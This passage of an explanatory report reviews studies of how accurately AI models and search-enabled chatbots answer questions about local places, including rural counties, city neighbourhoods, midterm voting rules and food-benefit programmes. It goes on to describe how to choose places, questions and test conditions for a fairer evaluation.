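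The paper attributes these results to "fundamental architectural limitations rather than simple knowledge gaps", but none of its experiments test this. The team compared finished models from several companies, and these models differ in training data, size and later training as well as design. A simple gap in knowledge would produce the same scores, because most county statistics appear on few web pages. Researchers could separate the explanations by giving a model the relevant census table and asking again. If it then answered correctly, its design did not cause the original error.

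Training data cutoffs are another possible cause. According to Almeida and colleagues, GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, before anyone had posted the Reddit threads behind 4,000 of the questions. GPT-4.1's data runs to July 2024, which may explain part of the 14-point difference between the two models on non-numerical questions. A model with no data on a 2024 event may still accurately answer questions about earlier events in the same county.

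### Do models do worse on rural counties?

LocalBench doesn't yet show how much accuracy differs between urban and rural counties. Gao and colleagues labelled every question as urban, suburban or rural, but their results tables combine the three. They describe the distribution as balanced, but only the statistical questions are. Subtracting those from the published totals leaves 4,783 Reddit and news questions about urban counties (55%) and 1,753 about rural ones (20%). The best score on non-numerical questions, 56.8%, therefore mostly reflects accuracy on urban and suburban counties.

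Two members of the team made the comparison in a later study, *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026), using more than 12,000 questions from the same three kinds of source. The direction of the gap depended on the source. On questions from local news, models did better on urban places, and their answers about rural ones had less "semantic depth". On questions from social media, models did worse on urban places. The abstract doesn't give the size of either difference. Semantic depth also isn't the same as accuracy, because an answer can be correct with little detail or include details the model made up.

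Gao and Thebault-Spieker attribute the urban penalty to slang and the complexity of online conversation in dense areas. That is plausible, but the questions may also have differed in difficulty. A big city's forum has thousands of members and might yield a question about the closure of one bar, while a rural county's forum might yield one about its only hospital, which regional newspapers also covered. Unless the evaluator asks matched questions, a model can score higher on the rural county because its question was easier. On the news questions, the choice of stories could instead explain some of the urban advantage, if rural papers report on smaller matters than city papers do.

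They also found that models answered questions about concrete, physical things better than questions about a community's relationships and shared knowledge. An evaluator who asks only about rivers, roads and buildings may therefore rate a model more highly than residents would.

### Newer models in city neighbourhoods

The evidence from 2026 models comes from cities. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. In each request, they described one of 320 invented users and asked for exactly ten restaurants within 5 km of the neighbourhood's centre. They then looked for every suggested name in a database of real venues.

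On average, 31.1% of the names had no match. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, with the rate falling from 35.2% for GPT-4o-mini to 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna, and from 31.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 23.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Giving GPT-6 Luna web search lowered the rate significantly in only two of the five cities, and it still did badly on mostly the same neighbourhoods. When the models had to choose from a list of 100 real venues, they invented almost none.

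These rates probably overstate how often a user would meet an invented restaurant. Chen and colleagues counted each distinct name once per neighbourhood, so a name that a model invented for one user counts as much as a real restaurant that it recommended to 300. Their matching rule also treats a real restaurant more than about 10 km from the centre as invented, and it could have done the same to restaurants that opened after the team obtained its database in 2024. A check against listings from 2026 found that the same neighbourhoods still had the high rates, although this doesn't establish that the rates themselves were right. The team also demanded exactly ten names, so the models could not give fewer.

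Models invented more restaurants in neighbourhoods with fewer visitors, fewer online reviews, fewer graduates and lower population density, as we would expect if a lack of text about a place makes invention more likely. But after controlling for these factors, models also invented more restaurants in higher-income neighbourhoods, so the pattern isn't simply that models serve poor areas badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that affluent areas may have more niche restaurants that residents know but few people write about.

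The pattern may not hold in the countryside, where density and review counts are far lower. The association with density was weak, and every neighbourhood in the study belongs to a large city. A village with one pub might be easier for a model than a suburb with 200 restaurants, or the model might invent pubs to fill a list of ten.

### Local tests outside the United States

Tests from other countries don't supply the missing rural figure. *GeoBenchmark* (Abayomi-Alli, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know where places are in relation to one another. For 809 electoral wards in England's metropolitan districts, the researchers generated some 39,000 questions about direction, distance and shared borders, such as whether one ward is east of another. They computed the answers from official boundary maps. The test doesn't sample rural districts, and the two models it covers,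 Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, are small.

Both models got about 55% of the yes-or-no questions right, when guessing would give 50%. On questions with three options, where guessing would give 33%, Llama scored 49.9% and Mistral 43.0%. Both chose the first option more than half the time, although it was right only a third of the time. According to the abstract, accuracy fell below 35% on the questions that combined three relations, but in the results table Llama scored 61.2% and Mistral 51.5% on the multiple-choice version of these, higher than their scores on single relations. The safest conclusion is that small models are barely better than chance at working out the relative positions of wards. This weakness in spatial knowledge is a poor guide to whether a larger model knows other local facts, such as when a ward's library closed.

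*LIBRA* (2025) measures bias in a local setting with more than 160,000 test cases drawn from New Zealand media, and includes a score for material beyond a model's knowledge. It found that models such as Llama 3 showed some biases but handled vocabulary specific to New Zealand better. Familiarity with local words is separate from freedom from bias, and testing for either does not measure how accurate a model's claims about a particular town are.

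LoFTI, a test for India, comes closer to measuring local factuality. Gao and colleagues describe it as requiring models to adapt general knowledge to an Indian state or city. Finding the local counterpart of a national fact is a useful skill to test, but states and cities are much larger than the least documented places.

The LocalBench paper's reference list gives the wrong titles for both of these tests, so searching for them by name is more reliable. Its entry for LIBRA has the title of a paper on multiplying sparse matrices, and its entry for LoFTI has the title of a study of bias in geographical recommendations.

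### The size of the rural gap

Within one country, models probably give poorer answers about rural places than urban ones when the facts come from local news. These studies don't support a direction for other kinds of questions. On facts from social media, the difference ran the other way, and no published study compares rural and urban counties on official statistics. The studies also don't give a reliable size for the gap, and their results are consistent with either a few points or 20. The gaps of 14 to 41 points between countries can't be used to estimate it, because differences in language, wealth and publishing between countries are not the same as those between a village and a city that share a government and a national press.

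LocalBench's public data could provide a first estimate of the gap between rural and urban counties without any new questions. Its statistical part covers 60 rural and 60 urban counties with the same 34 indicators, which should give about 1,020 numerical questions for each group. With accuracy around 13%, a difference of more than about 3 percentage points between the groups would be unlikely to arise by chance. That threshold would be somewhat higher if errors within a county tend to occur together. The analyst would have to remove indicators that are easier to guess for small counties, such as the number of public libraries, which in a rural county may well be one.

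Even then, the estimate would cover only facts that national bodies publish in the same form for every county. The gap could be wider for facts that depend on a local newspaper or a parish archive, because those are the sources where villages and cities differ most in how much is published.

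## What goes wrong when assistants search the web

Most of the results so far come from models with search off, but many people use assistants that search the web before they answer. The best evidence on these products comes from tests that journalists, charities and researchers ran before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Voting questions suit these tests because the right answer often depends on the user's state, county or street, and a public office is responsible for publishing it.

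### Voter guides for every county

The test with the widest geographical spread appeared in The Washington Post in October. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six popular chatbots for guides to the races and candidates at addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the results. They checked the congressional district, among other things, because every voter has a House race on the midterm ballot.

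They found that 48% of the guides named no district. Of the guides that did name one, 22% named the wrong one. The share of all guides with a wrong district is therefore

$$(1-0.48)\times 0.22 \approx 0.11$$

Of every 100 guides, about 48 named no district, 41 named the right one and 11 named a wrong one. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) correctly reports in its text that 48% named no district, but its subheading presents that figure as an error rate.

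Claude and Alexa+ gave a wrong district most often, for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity did so least often, but only because they usually named no district at all. Suppose one chatbot names a district in 20 out of 100 guides and gets 6 wrong, while another names a district in 90 and gets 18 wrong. The first produces a third as many wrong guides, but when it does name a district, it is wrong 30% of the time, compared with 20% for the second.

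Leaving out the district isn't always abstention either. A guide abstains if it states that the district couldn't be determined and links to the state's lookup tool. If it instead covers the governor's race and omits the House race without explanation, the voter can't tell from the guide that a race is missing. The 48% may include both kinds of guide.

The chatbots usually warned that a guide might contain mistakes, or pointed to an official lookup tool. But the warning often came below hundreds of words presented as fact, where a user could easily miss it, so the chatbots probably stated many of the wrong districts confidently. In a guide for an address in Wyoming, Claude wrote "Here's what I can confirm" and then listed a US Senate race between two people who were actually running for state treasurer and state superintendent of public instruction.

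Judging by the number of guides, Schaul and Duncan probably assigned each county to only one chatbot. The United States has about 3,140 counties and county equivalents, so six chatbots covering all of them would have produced nearly 19,000 guides. If each chatbot instead covered about 520 counties, the ranking compares chatbots on different counties. This is fair if the assignment was random, but small differences between chatbots would mean little.

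The national totals can't show whether rural counties did worse. But using every county gives rural places unusual weight, because about six in ten US counties are outside metropolitan areas and only about one American in seven lives in those counties. The 11% is therefore closer to an average over counties than to what an average voter would see.

The district question also varies in difficulty by place. Six states, including Wyoming, Vermont and the Dakotas, have a single House district, so anyone who knows the state knows the answer. These states contain about 190 counties, or 6% of the total. Elsewhere, a small rural county usually lies within one district, while a large urban county may be split among several, so the answer depends on the street. An assistant could therefore score equally well on rural and urban addresses while knowing less about the rural ones. A fair comparison would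 need matched questions, for example about rural and urban counties that each lie wholly inside one district.

### How a wrong district reached ChatGPT

Schaul and Duncan traced one of the errors to a website called myvotega.com, which ChatGPT cited when they asked it for a guide to an address in Burke County, Georgia, a county of about 25,000 people. The site, which labels much of its content as AI-generated, listed the county in the wrong congressional district, and ChatGPT repeated the mistake. Kevin Cronin, who runs the site, was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it and told the reporters, "I'm just a guy with a laptop." He has since corrected the page.

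The citation would have made this error harder to catch, because a careful user who followed the link would have found the same wrong district and might have taken it as confirmation.

One likely reason a search for Burke County's district would lead to a small site instead of an official one is how officials publish the information. District finders usually ask for an address and look it up on a map or in a database, and a chatbot's search tool may not be able to fill in the form. A page that lists each county's district in plain text is much easier to find and read. The result resembles a data void, a topic with so little reliable material online that poor material fills search results. Here, reliable material existed, but the assistant may have been unable to use it.

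*AI and Elections* (2026), from the nonprofit States United, describes a better way for an assistant to handle this situation. States United asked ChatGPT common voter questions in early 2026. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88.2% of its answers about where to find the nearest polling place, compared with 33.6% of its answers to other questions. States United attributes the difference to the fact that no assistant can match a voter's address to a precinct map, so it has to send the voter to the official tool. The same response would have been right for the Burke County address.

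Schaul and Duncan traced other errors, besides the one about Burke County, to voter-guide websites, many of which appeared to be AI-generated. AI tools largely produce theballotbrief.com, one of the sites the chatbots used most. Its founder told Schaul and Duncan that it draws on official government sources. AI-written pages can be correct, but a site that generates them for thousands of places may have nobody who knows Burke County and would notice a mistake in the county's entry.

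Web pages that repeat the same error are a problem for evaluators as well as users. SimpleQA required sources from at least two web domains, but this offers little protection if both sites generated their text from the same faulty page. Two matching pages about a small place may really be one source, so an evaluator should trace the claim back to an official record before adding it to the answer key.

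Some unreliable pages also imitate local journalism. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that websites of unknown origin were targeting important House races. ChatGPT used them in its responses, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Assistants also rely on real local journalism. In a large sample of election answers, local and regional outlets supplied 17% of the citations, compared with 10.8% for national outlets, according to Gardner (2026) in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Imitation sites probably face less competition in a county that has lost its newspaper.

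### Questions about state election rules

Other errors come from official rules that have changed. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation and extremism, tested six models with search on in June 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. The researchers asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, which gave 900 answers in each language. Seven questions were the same for every state, and the other eight covered the state's own rules or recent changes to them. Current and former election officials advised on the questions.

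The researchers wrote reference answers before marking any replies. They checked these answers against official sources, including the websites of secretaries of state and local election authorities, and reviewed news coverage of court cases and new laws. Each reference answer contained the basic fact and anything else they considered essential, such as deadlines, procedures, exceptions and upcoming changes. A language model then compared each reply with the reference answer and listed possible faults, and a team of seven analysts assigned the final codes.

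By this standard, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% had the core of the answer right but were unclear or left out something a voter might need. 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate, so about 12% could have given a voter false information. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or inaccurate. Most of the difference between the languages came from omissions.

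In English, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 89%, and Muse Spark lowest, at 61%. Muse Spark's score isn't strictly comparable, because the researchers had to collect its answers by hand through Meta's chatbot but queried the other models through developer interfaces. They also asked each question only once in each language, and a model may answer differently the next time.

In Arizona, a voter who relies on an outdated answer can lose their vote. If officials can't verify the signature on a mail ballot, the voter has a short time after election day to fix the problem. The limit used to be five business days in elections for federal office, but a temporary law changed it to five calendar days for 2024 to 2026. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old limit. Under that limit, the 2026 deadline would have been Tuesday 10 November, two days after the real deadline of Sunday 8 November.

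Facts about where and when people vote change often enough to leave many wrong pages online. Several states, including Texas and California, redrew their House districts between the 2024 and 2026 elections, so a page that gives the district for an address could have become wrong without anyone editing it. Jevin West, a misinformation researcher at the University of Washington, told Schaul and Duncan that such facts don't change very fast, which is true compared with breaking news.

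Comparing models can help locate the cause of an error. In Arizona, even the best model scored only 70% and the models' scores were close together, so de la Fuente and colleagues infer that current information was hard to find. In Ohio, where scores ranged from 30% to 83%, they think differences in the models' abilities mattered more. Such a comparison gives a useful first guess about the cause in a local test, but Gemini got the Arizona deadline right, which suggests that the right information was available to at least one model.

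How an evaluator words a question also affects the results. Utah requires mail voters to write four identifying digits on their ballots, but in 2026 it could still count a ballot without them if the signature matched. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. A test with only narrow questions would overestimate how much relevant information a model gives residents who ask general ones.

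A model might not search even when search is switched on. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. The researchers suspect that the models hadn't looked anything up for these answers. An evaluator should record whether search was available and whether the model used it for each answer.

The kind of source a model cited was a much poorer guide to accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, but government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's. An official page can be out of date, or the model can misread it.

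Georgia had the lowest share of outdated or inaccurate answers of the ten states, at 7%, but ChatGPT still put the state's Burke County in the wrong district. A model can explain a state's voting rules well and still be wrong about one of its counties. The researchers warn that their results may not extend to less visible civic matters, because elections attract far more official guidance and press coverage.

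### Why the published error rates differ

Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that Gardner founded, commissioned another large test. By late October the test had produced 151,872 answers from seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The questions were worded exactly like popular Google autocomplete suggestions and covered 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or misstated a fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

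Error rates varied widely around the average. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Scores can also depend on how testers access a model. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that developer interfaces may lack election safeguards that companies build into their consumer products. Local tests should use the consumer product where possible, since that is what residents use.

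The table compares the four tests. The last column counts only false or outdated claims, because the headline figures measure different things.

| Test | Questions | Places | Headline result | False or outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaul and Duncan | A full voter guide for an address | Every US county | 48% named no district; 22% of the rest named a wrong one | About 11%, counting districts only |
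| de la Fuente and colleagues | State voting rules | Ten states | 71% accurate and complete in English | 12% in English |
| Gardner | Popular searches about how to vote | 63 close races | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| States United | Common voter questions | Three states, second round | No factual errors | 0% |

The figures of 11%, 12% and 13.9% measure different things, so their similarity is largely a coincidence. The 11% figure covers a single fact in each guide, and a guide with the right district could still include a Senate race that didn't exist. The share of guides with any false claim is therefore at least 11% and could be much higher. The other two figures cover whole answers, most of them about rules that apply across a state.

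The choice of places also affects the rates. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly for recent changes in the law, court cases and past disputes, and they caution that their results don't estimate typical performance nationwide. The races in Innovating for the Public Good were among the most heavily reported in the country, so its questions about candidates were probably easier than the same questions about a safe rural seat.

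Much of the rest depends on how error is defined. States United found that factual error rates fell from 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google's AI in autumn 2025 to zero for both in early 2026. But it did not count omissions as errors, and 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor left out at least one candidate. The second round also covered three states instead of six. Partway through that round, Google began replacing its written summaries with lists of links, and one group of 79 responses contained only links. The zero is therefore better evidence of improvement for ChatGPT than for Google, because a list of links contains no written answer that could be wrong.

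Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI test in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. When the testers also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% failed.

A definition that counts only false claims can miss failures on local questions. In *The 2026 Midterms*, Finn, Bell and colleagues found that generative AI tends to skew its answers about elections towards the national level. Someone who asks about a county office may get an accurate account of the national campaign that doesn't answer the question.

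### Food benefits and county offices

Similar problems arise outside elections. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tested models on SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. The federal government funds it and states run it, but in ten states counties or other local bodies administer it. Vals AI wrote 459 questions with programme specialists and used 230 of them for its published scores. A typical question is whether a one-off work bonus affects a family's eligibility in Indiana.

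The company ran 13 models in June, with and without search, and with and without a chance to ask the user follow-up questions. Another model played the user. Average scores were as follows:

| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Single question and answer | 42.9% | 49.5% |
| Follow-up questions allowed | 50.0% | 56.3% |

Having a conversation helped about as much as searching the web. This makes sense for local services, because the right answer often depends on details that people leave out of their first question, such as where they live and who lives with them. A test that allows only one reply may underestimate an assistant that would have asked for those details.

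Claude Fable 5 scored highest, meeting 71.7% of all marking criteria when it had both search and conversation. Each question has about seven criteria, so a model could score about 71% by meeting five of the seven on every question, without making a single false statement. The score therefore doesn't measure how often answers are wrong, though Vals AI interprets it as wrong answers nearly 30% of the time. In a check, the automated judge disagreed with specialists on about a fifth of the criteria and was more often too strict than too lenient, so the true scores may be somewhat higher. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark because it considers the test saturated, and the June scores are a poor guide to newer models.

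Search didn't help every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 47.4% to 41.8% when it could search but not ask questions. GPT-4.1 similarly lost accuracy with search on LocalBench's non-numerical questions. Models that searched more didn't always score higher, either. When they could both search and ask questions, Kimi K2.6 averaged 45 searches per question and scored 53.4%, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 13 and scored 62.1%.

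Scores differed very little between states that run the programme themselves and states where counties run it. If local variation causes errors, scores should be lower where counties run the programme. The company's chart gives a median of 57.4% for state-run programmes and 55.8% for locally run ones, but its text gives 55.2% and 56.2%, so it is unclear which group scored higher.

But the comparison doesn't show that models know how county offices work. The questions weren't matched, and many concerned federal or state rules that are the same in every county. A disproportionate share came from California and New York, which are both locally run and widely written about. A state's average could also hide poor answers about its smaller counties.

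However, the specialists who reviewed individual topics found that models consistently struggled when an answer depended on the procedures of a state, county or local office, such as how to replace a benefit card or rearrange a missed interview. Much of this information is in internal manuals and staff training material that agencies haven't put online. An assistant that can't find the procedure would serve the user better by giving the office's telephone number than by describing how such offices usually work.

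## Choosing the places, the questions and the test conditions

No published test gives an error rate for villages, so an evaluator who wants that figure has to design a new test. The first step is to choose the places, because they determine which communities the result applies to.

### Drawing places from a complete list

A sampling frame is the list an evaluator draws places from. It should contain every place of the relevant kind, because the result doesn't apply to places that could not have been selected. An encyclopedia is a poor frame because it covers the places that somebody chose to write about, and models probably know those best.

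Choosing places for their good data causes a similar problem. For LocalBench's statistical questions, Gao and colleagues collected 34 indicators and removed every county that lacked a value for any of them. This left 681 of the 3,144 US counties counted by the CDC, the US public health agency, so the rule removed 78% of counties before the team drew its sample of 180.

A rule like this discards most places even when each indicator is nearly complete. Suppose that each of the 34 figures is missing for 4% of counties, independently of the others. The share of counties with a full set is then

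$$0.96^{34} \approx 0.25$$

Real gaps are unlikely to be independent. Statistical agencies often withhold a figure when it describes so few farms or businesses that readers could identify one of them, and this happens most in small counties. One of LocalBench's indicators is the share of cropland that farmers fertilised, so excluding counties with missing figures may also have removed some city counties with hardly any farms. LocalBench's 60 rural counties therefore represent only rural counties with complete statistics, and models may well do worse on the others. It would have been safer to draw the counties first and then drop only the questions with missing figures.

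The same bias can enter a small test later, if the evaluator finds that a sampled village has few records and replaces it with a better-documented one. Villages with few records are the main reason for running the test, so they should stay in the sample even if they end up with fewer usable questions.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Gazetteer Files*, updated for 2026, list every U.S. county, county subdivision, school district and "place". They don't include population, so an evaluator has to add it from the Bureau's *Vintage 2025 Total Population Estimates for Incorporated Places and Minor Civil Divisions*, which run to July 2025.

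The U.S. Census Bureau uses "place" in a technical sense that can mislead evaluators. Incorporated places exclude the towns of New England, New York and Wisconsin, according to HIFLD, a federal collection of map data. The bureau classes those towns as minor civil divisions and puts them in its file of county subdivisions, so an evaluator who used only the list of places would miss the town governments of rural Vermont. The list of places does include many communities without a government of their own. These are called census designated places, and they only have to contain "some housing and population", according to the bureau's *Series Information for Place State-based TIGER/Line Shapefiles, Current*. After combining the files, the evaluator should remove duplicates, because a town and the settlement at its centre often share a name.

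### Sorting places by size and remoteness

A simple random draw from such a list would produce too few large places for a comparison. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *America a Nation of Small Towns* (2020), about 76% of the country's roughly 19,500 incorporated places had fewer than 5,000 people, and almost 42% of those had fewer than 500. A random sample of 40 would include, on average, about 30 places with fewer than 5,000 people and perhaps one or two cities of more than 50,000. Stratified sampling solves this problem because the evaluator divides the list into groups, decides how many places to take from each, and draws at random within each group.

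US researchers often group counties by the USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural-Urban Continuum Codes*, which assign every county one of nine codes, three for metropolitan counties and six for nonmetropolitan ones. The table lists the 2023 definitions alongside LocalBench's labels. The definitions come from *About Rural-Urban Continuum Codes* by SEER, the US government's cancer statistics programme, and the population shares come from Purdue University's *The Rural Urban Continuum Code*.

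| Codes | Official definition | Share of US population, 2022 | LocalBench's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Metropolitan, divided by the size of the metropolitan area | 86.2% | Urban |
| 4–5 | Nonmetropolitan, urban population of 20,000 or more | 5.3% | Suburban |
| 6 | Nonmetropolitan, urban population of 5,000 to 20,000, next to a metropolitan area | 3.5% | Suburban |
| 7 | Nonmetropolitan, urban population of 5,000 to 20,000, not next to one | 1.8% | Rural |
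| 8–9 | Nonmetropolitan, urban population under 5,000 | 3.3% | Rural |

LocalBench wrongly labels counties with codes 4 to 6 "suburban". These counties are all nonmetropolitan, and most of what Americans call suburbs are in metropolitan counties, which LocalBench labels urban. A comparison between its suburban and rural groups would therefore compare two kinds of nonmetropolitan county. Some counties in the two groups differ very little, since a county with code 6 and a county with code 7 can have towns of the same size and differ only in whether the county borders a metropolitan area.

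The version of the codes also affects how counties are classified. The 2023 version raised the minimum population for an urban area from 2,500 to 5,000. Purdue University applied the 2013 and 2023 codes to the same population estimates and found almost three times as many people in code 8 counties under the 2023 codes. An evaluator who compares results from two years should therefore use the same version for both.

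County codes are also too coarse to identify villages. Ohio County, Indiana, has about 6,000 people but counts as metropolitan because it is near Cincinnati, while a nonmetropolitan county can contain a town of more than 20,000. The evaluator can choose counties by code and then choose places within them by population. For villages on the edge of a large city, the Center on Rural Innovation's *What is rural?* recommends codes for smaller areas, which identify rural communities inside large metropolitan counties.

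Outside the United States, the closest equivalent is the Degree of Urbanisation, which the UN Statistical Commission endorsed in March 2020. European Union/FAO/UN-Habitat/OECD/The World Bank's *Applying the Degree of Urbanisation* (2021) explains the method, which starts from a map of population in squares of 1 km²:

1. Adjoining squares with at least 1,500 people each form an urban centre if they contain at least 50,000 people in total.
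2. Adjoining squares with at least 300 people each form an urban cluster if they contain at least 5,000 people in total and aren't part of an urban centre.
3. All other squares are rural.
4. A municipality is a city if at least half its people live in an urban centre, and rural if more than half live in rural squares. Any other municipality belongs to a middle class of towns and semi-dense areas.

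A more detailed version has a separate class for villages, which the OECD defines as clusters of 500 to 5,000 people with a density of at least 300 per km². Scattered farms and hamlets fall into two further classes. An evaluator who sampled only these villages would leave out the farms and hamlets, which may be even less well documented.

### What each kind of question detects

A test with only one kind of question can miss categories of error. The table lists six kinds of question and the most likely reason for a wrong answer to each.

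| Kind of question | Typical subject | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Services and officeholders | Clinic hours, the name of the clerk | The model described a typical place or named a former officeholder |
| Boundaries and jurisdiction | The school district for a street | It took the nearest town or the postal address as a guide to a legal boundary |
| Local history | The year the school closed | It guessed a plausible date |
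| Namesakes and neighbours | The river that runs through one of several Putnams | It mixed up two places |
| Recent changes | A polling place that moved this year | It relied on old training data or an old page |
| Things that don't exist | The closing date of a museum the village never had | It accepted the premise and made up the details |

A single answer can contain more than one of these errors. Schaul and Duncan asked Google's AI Mode for a voter guide for an address in Maryland's 4th congressional district. It placed the address in the neighbouring 5th district and said Representative Steny Hoyer was facing a Republican challenger there, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. Errors about boundaries and errors about recent changes need different fixes. Testing them with separate questions would have shown how often the product made each one.

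When a question concerns a recent change, the evaluator should record the old answer, the new answer and the date of the change. Graders can then distinguish an outdated answer from an invented one. If search is off and the change is too recent for the training data, the model's best response is to abstain or to warn that the information may be out of date.

### Questions about things that do not exist

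Questions with a false premise are the most direct test of whether a model will invent facts about a place. They can also stand in for questions about poorly documented facts. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 terms and names, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", by recombining parts of real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, wording and type of item, the abstention rate on invented items correlated at 0.78 with the rate on rare real items, but at only 0.31 with the rate on common ones.

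The wording of a question strongly affected how often models treated invented things as real. Jung and Gonen found that six small open models did so 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant or referred to. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer and stronger model, showed the same pattern with invented names of events, works and places, treating them as real in 9% of replies to questions about existence, 14% about dates and 28% about locations. People who ask when a museum closed usually assume that there was a museum, so a test that asks only whether things exist would make models look safer than they are in use.

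A model can score well on questions about invented items by rejecting every item. Some of the models that Jung and Gonen found best at rejecting invented items also abstained more often on real ones. Each invented item therefore needs a real counterpart. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) includes such a pair in a multiple-choice question about Haidian District in Beijing, where the options include a real library, an invented "Silver Spoon Cafe" and "none of the other options". The question can show whether a model accepts an invented place, by choosing the café, or misses a real one, by choosing "none".

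Plausible names are easy to generate. *HalluLens* (2025) mixes parts of real names to make new animals, plants and medicines, and uses language models to invent businesses and events. Making sure that an invented thing never existed is harder. Jung and Gonen discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, but when they searched the web for a subset of the remaining names, 4.6% still seemed to exist. The risk of accidentally naming something real is greater in a village, where a café that closed in 1962 may have left no trace online. The evaluator should choose something that local records would have mentioned, such as a school, bank or railway station, and ask a local expert to confirm that the village never had one.

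Search often helps models handle questions with false premises, apparently because it finds no matches. But it may return a page about something with a similar name, and the model may then describe that instead without saying so. An evaluator who sees only a date from the reply won't notice, which is a reason to keep the reply's full text.

Open requests can also reveal invented details without putting a false premise in the question. When asked to list all the races on the ballot for an address in Missouri, ChatGPT included a US Senate race, although the state had none that year.

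### Consequence and obscurity

A fact's obscurity is separate from the harm a wrong answer would do, but a test score can easily mix the two. LocalBench includes a question about what percentage of a county's religious adherents belonged to the Southern Baptist Convention in 2020, but few residents would ever act on the answer. A wrong answer about where to take a sick child at night can do serious harm, even if the right answer is on the clinic's home page.

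One way to judge consequence is to ask what would happen to someone who acted on a wrong answer. de la Fuente and colleagues used a test of this kind when they marked voting information. They counted an answer as incomplete if its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still have a ballot rejected, miss a deadline or be turned away. An evaluator can extend this to other subjects by giving each question one of three ratings before any model answers:

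- **High:** a wrong answer could cost someone money, a legal right or medical care.
- **Medium:** it could cost a wasted journey or an afternoon on the telephone.
- **Low:** it would leave someone with a mistaken belief and no practical loss.

Residents should help write and rate the questions, because their ratings may differ from an outsider's. For example, an outsider might rate the closing date of a chapel as trivial, while a resident might know that it can help someone trace a burial record.

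The test should keep some low-consequence questions. Public bodies often have a duty to publish facts with serious consequences, so a test of only these facts could overstate how accurately a model answers questions about a place. Obscure questions also show whether the model will answer that it doesn't know, even when few people care about the fact. But the evaluator should report the two groups separately, because in a single average a wrong chapel date would cancel out a right answer about the clinic.

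### Matching questions between places

With matched questions, an evaluator asks the same thing about a large place and a small one, as WorldBench did with countries, so that a difference in score reflects the places and not the choice of subject. The question must apply to both places, and the answers must be of the same kind and from about the same date. If the city has a hospital and the village doesn't, a question about the hospital's visiting hours rests on a false premise for the village. Matching also rules out some worthwhile questions, such as those about a village's irrigation association, which has no counterpart in a city. An evaluator can still ask about the association but should leave the answer out of the comparison.

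Answers about large places can also be easier to guess. Before running the test, the evaluator should work out how a simple guessing rule would score in each group. If the rule does much better on the large places, the difference in the models' scores may partly reflect lucky guesses. That difference is then weaker evidence that the models know more about cities, though a wrong answer still matters to the villager who receives it.

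### Setting the test conditions

A model's score can depend on how the evaluator asks the questions. Asking every question with search off and then on shows whether the model failed to recall a fact or the public record lacks it. It also shows any errors that search introduces.

Consumer apps and developer interfaces can also give different results. A developer interface lets a program send hundreds of questions to a named version of a model, but may lack the app's safeguards. In Proof News' *The Multiple Faces of Claude AI*, a reporter got three different answers from the same Claude model, depending on whether the question went through the developer interface or the chat app. But the difference doesn't always change the overall result. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports a disagreement about this over the Innovating for the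 Public Good test. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, and the nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the website. If a test is too large to run by hand in the app, the evaluator can run a random tenth of the questions through both and report any difference.

Location settings affect answers whenever a product uses them to search. De la Fuente and colleagues set the location of each query to the state in question, which suits questions about state law. For a village, the setting should be the village or somewhere nearby, because a request for the nearest clinic sent from the state capital may bring up clinics there. Accounts can also carry information from one question to the next, so a correct answer about the village's county may help the model with the next question. The researchers cleared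 Meta's chatbot with its reset command after every question, but couldn't be sure that this removed everything. A fresh account and a new conversation for each question reduce the risk.

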